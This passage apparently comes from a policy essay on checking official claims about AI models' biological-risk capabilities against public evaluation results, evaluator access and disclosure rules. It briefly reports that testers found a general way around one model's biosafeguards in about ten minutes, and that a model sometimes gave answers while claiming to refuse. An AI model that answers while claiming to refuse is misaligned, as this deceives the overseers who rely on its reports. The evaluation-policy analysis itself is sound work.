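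A model's score also depends on how the tester counts refusals. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 70 right, it scores 42 percent when refusals count as failures, 60 percent when they are left out, and 72 percent when they count as successes. OpenAI publishes the first and third figures, and SecureBio often uses the second. Anthropic runs many of its tests on a version of the model trained without the usual refusals. On one of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests, where the mark was 80 percent, Astra scored 63 percent with refusals as failures and 90 percent with refusals as successes.

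A company can also change its own threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic made its CB-2 threshold harder to reach by redefining it from significantly helping threat actors to replacing scarce experts. Anthropic's system card called the change a clarification. The criticism looks right, because a model can help a great deal without replacing anyone, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still added new biological safeguards to Fable 5, so the narrower definition did not lead it to ignore the danger.

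Nobody can check an official's claim that a model "exceeds the industry's own danger threshold" unless the official names the company, the threshold and the date of its definition.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI has published chemistry and biology results since 2024, at varying levels of detail. In May 2024 it reported that leading models answered more than 600 private questions written by experts about as well as people with doctoral training. It gave the five models color names to hide their identities. Later that year it and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, published joint reports that named the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and gave biological results based partly on public question sets about ordinary research.

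The institute's December 2025 report on trends gave more substantive results but mostly did not name the models tested. It said that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus from its genetic sequence with AI as with the internet alone. It also reported that testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

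These publications withhold the private questions, the plans that participants wrote and the methods for defeating safeguards. Readers learn how large an effect was but not how to produce it. They still need to be careful with the fivefold figure because it concerns written plans, not laboratory work.

UK AISI's practice is good evidence that a government can safely publish totals, ratios and comparisons with experts. It is weaker evidence that a government can safely publish a dangerous result about a named model, because the joint reports of 2024 covered much less capable models. But the center that is now CAISI wrote the American half of those reports, so it has at least some experience publishing results about named models.

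The institute may also have biological findings that it has not released. In its system card, Anthropic describes UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5's cyber skills and alignment, and of the safeguards against cyber misuse. The card's chapter on biological risk has no section on the institute's work. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether UK AISI skipped biology or tested it and kept the results private.

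### One claim against the public record

Suppose a US official announces, "Our tests show that GPT-6 Astra gives people without laboratory training serious help in making a known dangerous virus." The public results used to check this invented statement are real.

| Public result | Effect on the claim | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treats Astra as High, its level for meaningful help to novices | Supports it | OpenAI did this as a precaution and says laboratory studies could change its mind |
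| Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22.1% | Supports it weakly | Other leading models also beat experts on these written questions |
| Astra scored 45% on fixing published laboratory procedures, even with refusals counted as correct; strong experts scored 54% | Counts against it | Astra passed OpenAI's other three tests of laboratory knowledge |
| Novices in the Boston laboratory trial did not clearly benefit from AI | Leaves it open | The trial was small and used models from mid-2025 |
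| Astra missed OpenAI's marks on all four tests for the Critical level | Leaves it open | Those tests concern new threats, not novices making known viruses |

The public record makes the official's claim plausible but does not establish it. Nothing in the table directly contradicts the claim, and only a laboratory trial with Astra could come close to settling it. It would be most useful to ask the official whether the government had run such a trial. If it had only tested Astra with more written questions, its secret evidence might add little to what OpenAI has already published.

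The public record is more useful for checking the official's claim if the official also says that only Astra needs restricting. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.8 percent on the virology questions, and Anthropic reports 56 percent for Mythos 5. Astra also did no better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two of SecureBio's other tests, scoring 65.9 percent against 66.5 on dangerous human pathogens and 61.6 against 67.6 on rare expert knowledge. These figures contradict a claim that Astra knows far more about dangerous biology than its rivals or its predecessor, but they don't rule out a difference in practical skills.

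If the official instead claimed that Astra could help experts design a new pathogen, the four missed marks would be evidence against that claim. SecureBio's tests of Astra partly support it. A version of Astra without the usual biological refusals reached 83 percent of published performance when rebuilding biological AI models from papers, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio also found that Astra was the first model that could produce usable protein designs within the test's limits on time and computing. The marks are provisional, because OpenAI set most of them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to revise them.

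### What outside testers cannot reach

SecureBio could learn more about Astra than about GPT-5.5 because OpenAI also gave it a version of Astra trained not to refuse biological requests. With GPT-5.5, frequent refusals spoiled part of the assessment. A government tester with an unrestricted version might find a serious danger that an equally careful outsider with the public product would miss. A model may also change between outside testing and release.

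Officials may know things about attackers that model tests cannot show. If intelligence agencies learn that a group has obtained a virus and is stuck on one step, a model that helps with that step is more dangerous than its test scores suggest. Outsiders cannot rebut this, but they can insist that officials specify whether a finding is about the model or about a particular group. Public test results can help check an agency's claim that a model crosses its threshold, but not a claim that a group has become more threatening.

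Laboratory trials are the most informative public evidence and the hardest to get. Developers had released better models by the time the results of the Boston trial came out. Written tests are much faster, but they are becoming less informative, because once every new model beats the experts, a higher score no longer shows whether a model has become more useful to an attacker. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say it is still unclear how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

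Companies also decide who may test their unreleased models and on what terms. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, access varies by developer, companies often define the scope of the tests, and nothing ensures that they act on the findings. Evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to soften criticism. SecureBio also has a financial interest, because it licenses its tests to several developers. It nevertheless published the finding that GPT-5.5 sometimes gave answers while claiming to refuse.

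The public and secret evidence may not be independent. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio also has a research contract with CAISI and takes part in a contract to supply biological evaluations to the European Union's AI Office. If CAISI used SecureBio's questions, a match between its secret result and SecureBio's public one would largely be the same test counted twice. CAISI could prevent this by naming the tests it used, without publishing any questions.

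### Giving evaluators a right to enter

Better access would remove several of these limits. A law could entitle qualified evaluators to test a version of each leading model without safeguards, with enough time to test it properly, and to publish their conclusions after a security check. Required audits could establish whether a company had left out unfavorable results. Evaluators embedded in a company could follow a model through training and see which version each team had tested, which would make them much harder to mislead than visitors with a week's access.

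SecureBio proposes a narrower rule that would have the federal government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models and fixed the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to cooperate, but if they could choose their own evaluator, they might look for a lenient one. A public body could prevent that by assigning evaluators from an approved list and paying them from a common fund.

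The two states most relevant here, California and Virginia, do not yet require outside evaluation of AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not require them to involve any. Virginia passed legislation in 2026 that only orders a study of independent verification. Under the system being studied, companies would submit their models voluntarily and earn a seal of approval if they met the standards, according to SecureBio. A company that expected to fail could therefore choose not to take part.

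Companies could reasonably object that each additional person with access to an unrestricted model could leak or misuse it. Evaluators could work on the company's own secure computers, so that they never held a copy. Confidentiality is the harder issue. If an embedded evaluator signs an agreement that lets the company veto publication, the public may get nothing it can use to check a government claim, so the terms of access should include the right to publish at least a short conclusion.
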